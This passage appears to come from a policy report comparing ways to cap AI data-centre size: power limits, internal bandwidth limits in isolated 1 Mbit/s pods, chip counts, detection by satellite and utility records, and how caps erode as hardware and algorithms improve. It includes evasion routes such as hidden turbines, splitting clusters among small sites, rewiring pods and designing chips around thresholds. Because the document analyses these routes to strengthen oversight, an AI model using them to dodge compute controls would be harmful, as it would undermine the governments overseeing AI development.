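The gain is much less certain for the H100. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran 16 H100s at limits from 200 W to 700 W, with 50 runs on each chip at each limit. On large matrix multiplications, each 100 W step between 500 W and 700 W added only about 10% to the speed, so a chip at 500 W kept about 83% of its full speed while drawing 71% of the power. If a rule limited only the accelerators' power, an operator could gain about 16% in total speed by running them at 500 W. That advantage disappears under a rule on IT power,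 because the reference facility also has about 750 W of other equipment per H100. Cutting the chip by 200 W reduces the total per chip only from 1,450 W to 1,250 W. The site would have room for 16% more chips, each 17% slower, and would lose about 4% of its total speed. The benchmark used 64-bit numbers on single chips, and AI training would probably lose less speed at lower power. Still, a broader definition of power clearly reduces the benefit of running chips below full power.

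Running finished models is often limited by memory, so the chips can slow down further without much effect. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that Blackwell GPUs answering one request at a time produced about 48 tokens (pieces of words) per second whether the power limit was 400 W or 600 W. At 300 W, throughput fell by a factor of 3.1, so lowering the limit works only down to a point. *The Joule Point* (2026) estimates that a 1 MW supply would serve about 50% more requests with about 5,500 of Nvidia's older A100s at their most efficient setting than with chips at full power. That is about 180 W per chip, which leaves almost nothing for servers and cooling, so a real site would gain less.

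Nvidia now sells software for this purpose, which adjusts chip settings and moves unused power from one rack to another. According to Nvidia, tests with finished models showed that operators could set aside 90 kW for a GB200 rack instead of 125 kW with no loss of throughput, so 39% more racks fit within the same power. For Rubin, the company projects up to 40% more GPUs. These are Nvidia's figures for its own product, but they come from the same calculation that Meta's engineers make.

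Drafters should specify whose power figure counts. Nvidia's documentation for the same software uses 227 kW as the rated power of a Vera Rubin rack, while the company's tests provisioned 101 kW. A 100 MW cap on rack power would permit 440 racks at the first figure and 990 at the second. Counting each rack at its rated maximum, whatever its settings, would prevent operators from fitting more racks under the cap by running them slowly. But the rule would then rely on the manufacturer's rating, which the manufacturer can lower. Ardestani and colleagues note that the industry has already begun to offer accelerators at different power limits.

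A cap on the power the site actually draws avoids disputes about ratings. A sensible limit would be based from the start on the assumption that operators will run their chips at the most efficient setting. The site's equipment also makes the cap harder to exceed, because an operator would need switchboards and cooling sized for the full load to return 83,000 slowed chips to full speed.

### Generators, batteries and other loads

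The grid connection is the least useful of the five quantities for a size cap because operators can get power elsewhere. TechSpot reports that Colossus 2 started on batteries and on gas turbines across the state line. The Abilene site also has gas turbines. A facility with a 100 MW grid connection and 80 MW of turbines can run a 180 MW load, so a rule has to add up every power source or, more simply, measure the power that reaches the computers.

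Batteries can lower a facility's peak draw from the grid without changing its average. Suppose a facility uses 160 MW for twelve hours of the day and 80 MW for the other twelve. With 480 MWh of batteries, ignoring losses, it could draw a constant 120 MW from the grid and comply with a 120 MW cap on its connection. This wouldn't help much with a training run that runs day and night, but it would help a facility that serves customers mostly in office hours. Measuring IT power prevents this because the meter then sits between the batteries and the IT equipment.

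A campus may include offices, a factory or ordinary cloud servers, so its total power use doesn't show how much goes to AI. If the cap covers only AI power, the operator has an incentive to overstate the other uses. When the utility reports 180 MW, for example, the operator might attribute 60 MW to its other business, and only separate meters or an inspection could test that claim.

A cap on total power would avoid this dispute but would catch many facilities that drafters don't care about. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate by Goldman Sachs that more than 80% of data-centre power went to uses other than AI. The share has probably fallen since then because companies have built so much AI capacity. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, and some reach 500 MW. A cap of 100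 MW would prohibit several mines that have no AI accelerators. It would allow most scientific supercomputers. El Capitan, one of the largest, draws about 30 MW, though it would exceed a cap of 10 MW.

Some of the facilities caught by mistake would be government sites running classified systems, which Scher and Thiergart expect states to keep closed to foreign inspectors. The cap could avoid these mistakes by counting only power that goes to accelerators and the equipment that serves them, but an inspector would have to go inside to identify those racks, and could then count the chips instead.

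### Seeing power from outside

According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling equipment is the best guide to size. The researchers use it to estimate IT power, as described earlier, then multiply by the peak PUE to get facility power.

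Backup generator capacity is a weaker guide to a site's peak power. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site in a blackout, so the total capacity in an air-quality permit may match peak power. At some sites, and increasingly at the largest ones, the total is far lower.

Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power of each building at Abilene, some from reports of the power capacity and others from models of the cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. That is good agreement for outsiders, but the highest estimate is still 37% above the lowest. If a government set a cap of 160 MW per building, the estimates would fall on both sides of it.

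Images of cooling equipment show how much power a site could draw but not whether it is running. Thermal images help show whether it is, because working cooling units are warm. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal and video footage from drones to establish when a data centre has started operating and what kinds of cooling and power equipment it has. A government that wanted to hide a facility could refuse drones access to its airspace, but satellites don't need permission to pass overhead.

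The main evidence on how small a facility satellites can find comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in the available sample and missed every one below 10 MW. The four it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the sample must have contained none between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

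Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of facilities above 10 MW, and a perfect score on eight sites would mean much less than one on eighty. They also don't give the number of false alarms, which matters for a search because a program that flags one warehouse in a hundred would give inspectors too many warehouses to check. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Cooling equipment also makes a limit near 10 MW plausible. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so the towers of a 10 MW data centre would stand out. A 1 MW data centre would use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a 100 kW one would need only ordinary air conditioning.

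Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100s. If Clymer's figures refer to facility power, the overheads above reduce that to between 5,000 and 7,000 H100s. But with hardware as efficient as Abilene's and a PUE of 1.3, 10 MW supports about 9,500 H100-equivalents, so their estimate is about right for newer chips. Under either conversion, a facility near a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents is far above the detection limit unless its owner makes an effort to hide it.

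### Utility records and meters

Electricity companies know how much power each customer uses, and data centres use it in an unusual pattern. Most commercial buildings draw much more by day than by night, while a data centre's load is high and nearly flat. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and crypto mines also have high, nearly flat loads, so a regulator who searched utility records for flat loads of 10 MW would find them as well as data centres.

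The number of candidate sites is manageable but uncertain. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. They thought this was probably an undercount because they lacked data on Chinese sites and companies' private data centres. The estimate also predates most of the recent construction. Epoch AI's list of 96 sites is much newer, but it includes only AI facilities, and Epoch estimates that it covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 78%).

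Utility records are most useful in combination with overhead images, because each can reveal sites the other misses. A data centre inside an old factory might look ordinary from above but show up in the utility's records. One with its own turbines would be missing from those records, but the turbines and cooling equipment would be visible. Splitting the chips among small sites defeats both methods. Scher and Thiergart compare the power use of a site with 5,000 H100s to that of about 5,500 American homes, and consider that too little to identify the site. They also note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state could probably supply hundreds of megawatts in secret.

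Power is easy to meter inside a facility, but the choice of meter and method affects the reading. Ardestani and colleagues found that the sensors built into Meta's rack power supplies consistently read too high, probably because the manufacturer built in a safety margin. They compared these sensors with an oscilloscope on a single rack and with the sensors on the electrical panels that feed several racks. The panel sensors were more accurate, but one panel can feed both accelerator racks and other equipment.

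A rule also needs an averaging period. Power draw swings within seconds during training, and a main switchboard can carry 20% more than its rating for about 45 seconds before its breaker trips. A cap on the highest instantaneous reading would penalize facilities for brief spikes, while a cap on the yearly average would let a facility run far above the limit for months and then idle. Utilities often bill large customers on their highest 15-minute average, and that measure would suit a size cap too.

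If a power cap covers cooling, the same chips doing the same work could comply in January and exceed the cap in July. At Meta's site, the cooling equipment drew more power in summer, and for short periods more than the planners had allowed for. Meters on the IT equipment alone, sealed by the inspectors and read over 15-minute periods, would avoid this seasonal effect and would probably be accurate to within a few per cent. Inspectors would need access to the building's electrical rooms to use them.

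### Megawatt thresholds already in law

Several governments already use megawatts in their rules for data centres, mainly to decide who pays for new power lines and who must cut back when electricity is short.

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers customers that ask for a new or larger grid connection and would have a total load of 75 MW or more at a single site. The state's utility commission can lower that threshold. The law sets connection standards for these customers and requires new ones to be able to reduce their demand in an emergency. It applies to both smelters and data centres, which makes sense because the grid has to carry the load whatever it is for.

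Oregon's POWER Act, also from 2025, applies only to computing facilities that use, or can use, more than 20 MW. Utilities must charge them separately so that other customers don't pay for infrastructure built for data centres. Ohio's regulators approved a tariff with a similar aim for the utility AEP Ohio in 2025. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need each month, even if they use less. The tariff discourages them from overstating their needs, as a size cap would.

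In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked regulators to write standard rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission grid. Since 2024, the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy and water use, with exceptions for defence.

None of these rules limits how large a data centre may be, and most of their definitions would work poorly for a size cap. The Texas test depends on a request to the grid, so it would miss a site that ran entirely on its own turbines. Oregon's phrase "able to use" is better because it covers capacity that an operator has installed but not switched on, though it still counts ordinary cloud servers. The European definition is the closest fit for a size cap, since it counts installed IT equipment and leaves out the cooling, but operators report the figures themselves.

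## Limiting internal networking bandwidth

Caps on chip count, FLOP/s or megawatts limit how much hardware a facility can contain. A cap on internal networking bandwidth limits how much of that hardware can work on one job, but not the total. An operator could still keep a million accelerators in one building as long as they worked in small groups that barely communicated with each other. This kind of cap therefore suits a drafter worried about large training runs far better than one worried about a huge number of models running at once.

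### The layers of a cluster network

Inside a standard H100 server, the eight chips exchange data over NVLink at 900 GB/s per chip. Data going to another server leaves through a network card, usually one per chip, at 400 Gbit/s. Traffic between pods (groups of servers) passes through more layers of switches. Some operators buy enough switches to give every chip its full 400 Gbit/s across the whole facility, while others buy fewer and have chips share the links between pods.

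Manufacturers quote NVLink speeds in gigabytes per second, adding up both directions, but they quote network card speeds in gigabits per second (eight gigabits to a gigabyte) for one direction. The H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth is therefore 3,600 Gbit/s each way, nine times the speed of its network card. A cap written as "400" without units could mean anything from 200 to 3,200 Gbit/s in each direction.

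In Nvidia's newer racks, NVLink joins 72 GPU packages, so the fastest connections now span a whole rack rather than a single server. Drafters would therefore do better to define a pod by the speed of its links than by the enclosure that holds the chips.

### Gradients and tokens

Developers usually train a large model by giving a copy to each of many groups of chips, and each group works on different text. In each step, every group computes a correction, called a gradient, for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up). The groups have to average their gradients before the next step, so each one sends a number for every parameter and receives one back.

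A model with 10^12 parameters has 10^12 gradients. At 16 bits each, sending them takes 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 TB, in each direction at every step.

| Link | Speed in each direction | Time to send 10^12 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink of one H100 | 3,600 Gbit/s | 4.4 seconds |
| One network card | 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds |
| Threshold for a "networked cluster" in Scher and colleagues' treaty | 25 Gbit/s | 11 minutes |
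| Fast 5G phone | 500 Mbit/s | 9 hours |
| Limit for a whole pod in Scher and Thiergart's proposal | 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |

In practice, the chips in a group share the work, so 128 chips that each use their own network card can send the same gradients in about a third of a second. A limit on the whole pod prevents this because all 128 chips have to share the same 1 Mbit/s.

A finished model needs to exchange much less data with the outside. Text goes in and out as tokens, and each token can be sent as its number in the model's vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. A million tokens, roughly the length of eight novels, would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in 17 seconds. A bandwidth limit set between the needs of training and those of running a model could therefore allow the chips to run models but prevent them from training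 one together.

### Per chip, per pod or in total

A per-chip cap limits how fast each accelerator can exchange data with others. Regulators can apply it to the product before anyone buys it, which makes it convenient for export controls. But it doesn't limit the number of chips, and the facility's total bandwidth grows with every chip the operator adds.

A cap per pod needs to limit both the number of chips with fast links to each other and the rate at which the whole group exchanges data with everything outside it. Together, these limits determine how much hardware can efficiently work on one training run.

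A total for the facility is the hardest limit to define well, though it seems closest to the other metrics. Engineers usually describe a whole network by its bisection bandwidth, which is the smallest total bandwidth between any two equal halves of its chips. If every chip in the reference facility could use its full 400 Gbit/s, the bisection bandwidth would be 20 million Gbit/s. If the same chips were in 781 pods of 128, and each pod had a 1 Mbit/s connection to the rest, it would be about 0.4 Gbit/s.

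Bisection bandwidth can miss a large cluster inside a larger facility. Suppose 10,000 of the reference facility's chips have full-speed links to each other and the other 90,000 have none. The equal split that cuts the least bandwidth puts all 10,000 in the same half and cuts no links, so the bisection bandwidth is zero. A cap per pod catches this cluster because the cluster has far more than 128 chips.

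### The A800 and the H800

The United States has already tried limiting bandwidth with a cap per chip. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It required a licence for chips whose processing performance, calculated much like TPP, reached 4,800 and whose links reached 600 GB/s.

The link test added up the transfer rates in both directions across every connection except those to memory. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the threshold rate, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid it by lowering the rate with a software setting that customers could reverse. *Fortune* (2023) explains that the government targeted fast links because they make chips especially suitable for networking in data centres and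 supercomputers.

The restrictions covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could keep a chip's computing speed and slow its links. The company had warned that the first restrictions put $400 million of quarterly sales in China at risk. Its A100 chip had links of 600 GB/s, exactly at the threshold, and The Express Tribune reports that the new A800 had 400 GB/s. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* identifies the slower link as NVLink.

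Euronews (2022) reported in early November, a month after the rule came out, that the A800 was already in production. Nvidia's spokesperson said that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". At least two Chinese server makers were offering it, one in a product it had previously advertised with the A100.

The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, followed in 2023. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reported that the plug-in card version had 300 GB/s of networking bandwidth, compared with 600 GB/s for the H100 card.

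The slower links were only an inconvenience. An A100 takes 6.7 seconds to send 10^12 gradients over NVLink, and an A800 takes 10. The limit also had little effect on the network between servers, because that network was already much slower than 600 GB/s. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test. In its press release, BIS attributed the decision to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. In the new rule itself, BIS explained more specifically that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips around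 the parameter that BIS removed.

Under the new rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to subject a data-centre chip to export controls. The agency also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area. Export Compliance Daily reports that officials expected the density test to capture the A800 and H800. But removing the link test would have been enough to capture both chips, because the A800's TPP is slightly above the threshold and the H800's, which equals the H100's, is more than three times the threshold.

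The published rule also contradicts itself. BIS tells one commenter that it "retains this parameter", but the thresholds in the same document include only TPP and density. The reply looks like a drafting error. US policy still takes some account of link speeds, and the laboratory tests for exports to China check them too.

The 2022 rule was easy to get around partly because it joined its two tests with "and", so a manufacturer could avoid it by failing either one. The rule also had a lower category of less strictly controlled chips, which, according to Berkeley Lab, included any chip that reached either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s. Slower links alone would not have taken a fast chip out of that category.

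The other feature was a threshold so close to the speed of existing products that Nvidia had to cut the A100's links by only a third. The experience is good evidence against a per-chip limit set just below the best product on sale, but much weaker evidence against a limit that cuts bandwidth by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

### Pods that communicate at 1 Mbit/s

Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of that second kind. Operators would arrange their accelerators in pods of 128 H100s, or 16 servers, with fast links inside each pod. A special switch would connect each pod to everything outside it at either 1 Mbit/s or a normal speed such as 400 Gbit/s. The switch's position would be visible to inspectors and cameras. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 because Meta mostly used groups of that size to train Llama 3.1 405B, and because a pod that large can run big models efficiently.

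Their calculation of the slow speed begins with the bandwidth training needs. Llama's 405 billion gradients take up about 810 GB, and a training step took about 6.2 seconds, so a pod would have to send and receive about 131 GB/s to keep up.

The estimate for running the model starts from Meta's report that 16 H100s could read about 5,000 tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 for a pod. At 17 bits per token, the pod needs 85 KB/s, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

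Scher and Thiergart don't rely on the whole of that gap, since developers can train with much less communication than Meta used. They assume that a determined violator could reduce communication by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 MB/s. They set the limit at 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s) to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

A 125 KB/s link leaves little spare capacity for a pod's text traffic. A pod that only reads text would use 85 KB/s, so one that read 50% faster would fill the link. Writing is slower and would use only about 17 KB/s. The reading estimate is a deliberate upper bound, and operators could compress the tokens, but the text fits less easily than one would expect from the factor of 1.5 million.

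A violator could also split the model's layers among the pods. The pods would then have to pass on intermediate results for every token. In Llama, these are 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 262,000 bits, while the token itself needs 17. Scher and Thiergart work through a case in which 128 pods train a model designed to pass on less data per token than Llama, and the pods could process 12.5 tokens per second. Even if better methods made this 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

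The limit makes loading a model into a pod impractically slow, since Llama would take 75 days at 1 Mbit/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators could occasionally set the switch to its fast position, for example once every 48 hours. Scher and Thiergart leave the details to later work.

In one minute at 400 Gbit/s, a pod can receive 3 TB, which averages 139 Mbit/s over 48 hours, or 139 times the nominal limit. A rule would need to cap the data moved in each transfer window as well as the window's length. It could also make the window one-way, since a pod has to receive a model but has no comparable need to send one out, whereas pods that train together must both send and receive data.

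### Where the argument could fail

Each pod must be too small to do much harm by itself. At 50% utilisation, 128 H100s would take about six months to reach the prohibition limit of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty, and less than two days to reach its monitoring threshold of 10^22. The reference facility could run 781 such pods, so in six months it could train 781 models of 10^24 FLOP each, but not a single model using all of that computation. Isolation in pods of 128 is therefore a reasonable defence against training runs of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but a poor way to enforce the treaty's much lower limits.

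Smaller pods would solve this but would make it harder to run large models. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. A model with 10^13 parameters at 8 bits each would take up nearly all of the 10.2 TB in a pod of 128 H100s, leaving almost no room for users' data. Pod size limits the size of the models that operators can run, as well as those they can train. Some drafters might want the limit on running models, and Scher and Thiergart mention pods of only four chips as a way for a data centre to show that it isn't running very large ones.

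How well this limit works depends on how little data chips can exchange and still train a model. Researchers have developed methods in which groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange smaller updates. Scher and Thiergart assume these methods reduce the data exchanged by a factor of 10,000. That figure combines savings from separate experiments, most of them on models far smaller than the leading ones, so the actual savings could be lower or higher. A reduction of that size shrinks the gap between the data needed for training and for reading text from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150. If methods improved by another factor of 100, isolated pods could train together at nearly full speed over the same link that carries their users' text. Scher and Thiergart think the gap is unlikely to close, but they expect regulators would have to change the limit over time.

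A change in how models are trained would be harder to handle. Developers increasingly have a model produce large amounts of text and then train on the best of it. Producing the text is inference, which the limit permits. At the speeds Meta reported for Llama, the 781 pods in the reference facility could generate and send out about 540 billion tokens a day, with each pod using well under 1 Mbit/s. If producing such text took up most of the computation in a training run, only the rest would need chips with fast links.

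The limit also obstructs some harmless uses. A 2 MB photograph would take 16 seconds to leave a pod, which could send nothing else in that time, and ordinary video could not be sent as fast as it plays. Scher and Thiergart suggest that pods for images and video could have faster links and closer supervision, while most pods would handle only text. They concede that in some cases regulators might have to prohibit such uses and accept the loss.

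### Building the limit into chips

The switch in this proposal is outside the chips, so an operator who removes it has ordinary accelerators again. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs that put the limit inside the hardware.

In the fixed-set design, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each one to use fast connections only with the others. A tamper-resistant component certifies that the pod has not been altered. The chips check for changes, such as modified firmware or an added chip, and stop working if they find any. The limit still applies if the owner moves the pod.

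Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so fixed sets need a way to replace broken chips that can't also be used to add extra ones. O'Gara and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

The adjustable-cap design gives each chip a cryptographic identity. Before two chips exchange data, each checks the other's identity, and neither will communicate with more than a set number of chips. Only an authority such as a regulator can raise that number. The chips check it periodically and reduce or stop their communication if the authority has lowered it. An operator could receive permission for a larger cluster without buying new hardware, but an attacker could target a single number.

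Both designs need a component that can count the connected chips, and each candidate has a drawback. Operators already use management software that shows them the whole cluster, including several Nvidia programs. O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether regulators could require such software without giving operators an easy way to tamper with it, or make it work across the many kinds of equipment that data centres use. The same doubt applies to the anti-clustering software in the US draft of March 2026 if it runs under the recipient's control. Chips and switches are harder to tamper with, but each can detect only its immediate neighbours.

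Encryption may be a way around this. Each chip would encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and an authority would issue keys to only as many chips as the rule permits. A chip without a key could be on the same network but couldn't use any data it received. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but its NVLink ports would probably need additional circuits. If manufacturers don't add them, chips could instead authenticate each other at random intervals, which would be less secure.

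O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an attacker may not need to compromise every chip, because a few compromised devices could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. Data might also take a slower route through the servers' main processors. A chip count is harder to evade in this respect, since an operator who wants 20,000 extra accelerators has to hide all of them.

### Checking the network

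Inspectors cannot determine a facility's bandwidth from satellite images or electricity meters, so checking it requires access to the facility, the equipment or the operator's data.

Inspecting cables and switches requires the most physical access and would use the same spot inspections and cameras as a chip count. In the reference facility, inspectors could concentrate on the 781 points where a pod's permitted link leaves it, but they would also have to confirm that no other link existed. Forbidden cables and radio transmitters are small. One device as fast as a 5G phone would give a pod 500 times its permitted bandwidth, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in metal that blocks radio signals. Missing one cable can defeat the limit for a whole pod, while missing one accelerator changes a count of the reference facility by one part in 100,000.

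The operator reveals relatively little in return. Inspectors don't need to see the model's weights, training data or code. They would learn how many chips of each kind the operator has and how it arranges its pods, which some companies consider a trade secret. If the special switch also recorded traffic, regulators could estimate how much text each pod handles and hence how busy the operator's services are.

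| Method | Access needed | What it reveals | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting cables and switches | repeated entry to the halls, cameras | chip models, layout of pods and network | possible today |
| Sealed two-speed switches | installation at every pod, control over who makes the switches and cables | volume of traffic, if the switch records it | under two years, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
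| Limits built into chips | the manufacturer's cooperation, possibly no visits | which chips connect to each other | research stage |
| Operator's management software | a data feed from the operator | a detailed map of the cluster | in use, but not designed to constrain its own operator |

Scher and Thiergart rate the two-speed switch as highly feasible because it needs little new technology. They expect secure hardware inside new chips to take two to five years, including the time to replace older chips. An intermediate option is to control each existing chip's connections with a secure processor beside it, in an enclosure that shows or resists tampering. They estimate this would take one to three years.

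Network limits are also the quickest of these limits to undo. An operator at a cap of 100,000 chips has to obtain more hardware before it can exceed the cap by much, which takes time and leaves records. If its 100,000 chips are instead split into isolated pods, it needs only cables and switches to join them. Scher and Thiergart see this partly as an advantage, since governments could permit large training runs again without replacing any chips, and an easy exit might make states more willing to sign. But a state could also leave the agreement and have a full-size training cluster as soon as its technicians finished the wiring.

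## How each metric ages as chips improve

Suppose each cap starts at the level of the reference facility (100,000 H100s, 145 MW of IT power, 1.58 billion TPP) and nobody revises it for five years.

The best long record of growth rates is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, because they had 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Their power roughly doubled each year.

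If chips get 1.6 times as fast each year, they will be 10.5 times as fast after five years, and a cap of 100,000 accelerators would then permit about a million H100-equivalents. The margin of error in that rate gives a range of 7.6 to 14 times. The typical AI chip improved more slowly, by 1.38 times a year at 16-bit precision, or about 5 times over five years. But a cap on chip numbers gives operators a strong incentive to buy the fastest chips, as the operators of the leading systems did, so 10 times is the better guide.

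How much more computing speed a fixed megawatt cap allows as chips improve depends on the calculation. If speed grows 2.5 times a year and power 2 times, speed per watt grows 1.25 times a year, or about 3 times over five years. The researchers also measured efficiency system by system and found a gain of 1.34 times a year, or 4.3 times over five years. Most of the difference comes from rounding. They found that power doubled every 13 months, which is 1.9 times a year, and using that figure instead of 2 brings the two results close together.

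Newer data suggest that efficiency is improving somewhat faster. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in IT power since mid-2024. Dividing the first trend by the second gives an efficiency gain of a factor of 1.43 a year, or about 6 over five years. These trends cover only two years and a handful of sites.

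| Cap fixed today | Assumed gain per year | Permitted after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators | 1.6 times per chip | 1,050,000 H100-equivalents |
| 145 MW of IT power | 1.34 times per watt | 430,000 |
| 145 MW of IT power | 1.43 times per watt | 590,000 |
| 1.58 billion TPP | none | 100,000 |
| Link speed per chip | not applicable | no limit on the total |

Chips improve less smoothly than yearly rates suggest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows that the computing speed a dollar buys barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Switching chip designs can have the same effect as waiting for a new generation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt and Meta's in-house MTIA chip at 2.1 trillion.

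A cap on the number of chips can loosen noticeably within a single quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing capacity doubled, so the average chip shipped was about a fifth faster.

### Three generations of Nvidia chips

The same calculation works with real products. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, with Blackwell between them. The table uses the Blackwell GPU in the GB200. For Rubin, it uses Nvidia's training speed, which is the lower of the chip's two ratings. Power per GPU is the power rating of the whole server or rack divided by the number of GPU packages in it.

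| | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Server or rack power per package | 1.28 kW | 1.74 kW | 3.15 kW |
| NVLink speed, both directions | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s |
| Network card speed, one direction | 400 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s | 1,600 Gbit/s |
| Packages joined by NVLink | 8 | 72 | 72 |

The reference facility's servers draw up to 128 MW. If drafters had used this facility's power, chip count or total TPP as the cap when the H100 was new, an operator could now install the following under each cap.

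| Cap | With H100s | With Blackwells | With Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 packages | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 885,000 |
| 128 MW of servers | 100,000 | 186,000 | 358,000 |
| 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 | 100,000, from 39,600 packages | 100,000, from 11,300 packages |

Over the four years, speed per package multiplied by 1.7 each year and speed per watt by nearly 1.4, both close to the long-run trends. If we used Rubin's higher rating, the one for running models, the last column would be 1.26 million H100-equivalents under the chip cap and about 510,000 under the power cap.

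### Whether a fixed link speed loses force

A limit on each chip's link speed gets stricter as chips improve. Nvidia had to cut the A100's NVLink speed by only a third to meet the 2022 US threshold, but it would have to cut a Rubin chip's by five-sixths. Even so, the limit doesn't cap the facility's total size.

The number of chips connected by fast links has grown much faster than the speed of those links. Eight H100s joined by NVLink have a combined TPP of about 127,000, and a rack of 72 Rubins has about 10 million, roughly 80 times as much. A rule that slowed only the network cards between servers or racks would not affect any of that growth.

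The same problem affects Scher and Thiergart's isolated pods. If the rule permits 128 chips per pod and an operator replaces H100s with Rubins, each pod grows to about 1,130 H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then take three weeks inside one pod instead of six months. Drafters could instead cap the pod's TPP at its original level, which would allow 14 Rubins. At 288 GB each, those would have 4 TB of memory, compared with 10.2 TB in the original pod, so the new pod could not run large models that the original could.

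The pods' 1 Mbit/s connection limit ages in the opposite direction, becoming more restrictive as chips improve. A pod of 128 H100s that only reads text already uses about two-thirds of the permitted bandwidth. If reading speed rose in line with TPP, a pod of 128 Rubins would need six times the limit, and operators could fairly complain. Regulators could raise the limit in proportion without making joint training easier, because faster pods also need to exchange gradients more often.

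### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

A cap on FLOP/s does best in the five-year comparison because the comparison measures FLOP/s. But the cap's drafters care about what those operations can produce, which has been rising quickly.

Hardware accounts for part of the rise in how much agent work each FLOP/s supports. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while their total 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Each FLOP/s therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. A FLOP/s cap meant to limit large numbers of running models would have become considerably weaker over that year.

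Most of the research concerns training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so they show how much extra computation improves capability when the method stays the same. Any further improvement among leading models comes from better methods. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a range of 1 to 50. Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20, a result the researchers are suspicious of but had no strong reason to leave out.

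*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four other estimates and gets a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. One of the four comes from the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. With the effect of better hardware removed, the computation needed fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The lowest of the four is about 1.1.

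Small differences between yearly rates become enormous over five years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5 times | 8 times |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5 times | 100 times |
| Trend cited by Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 240 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 times | 7,800 times |
| Tadepalli, high end | 7.5 times | 24,000 times |

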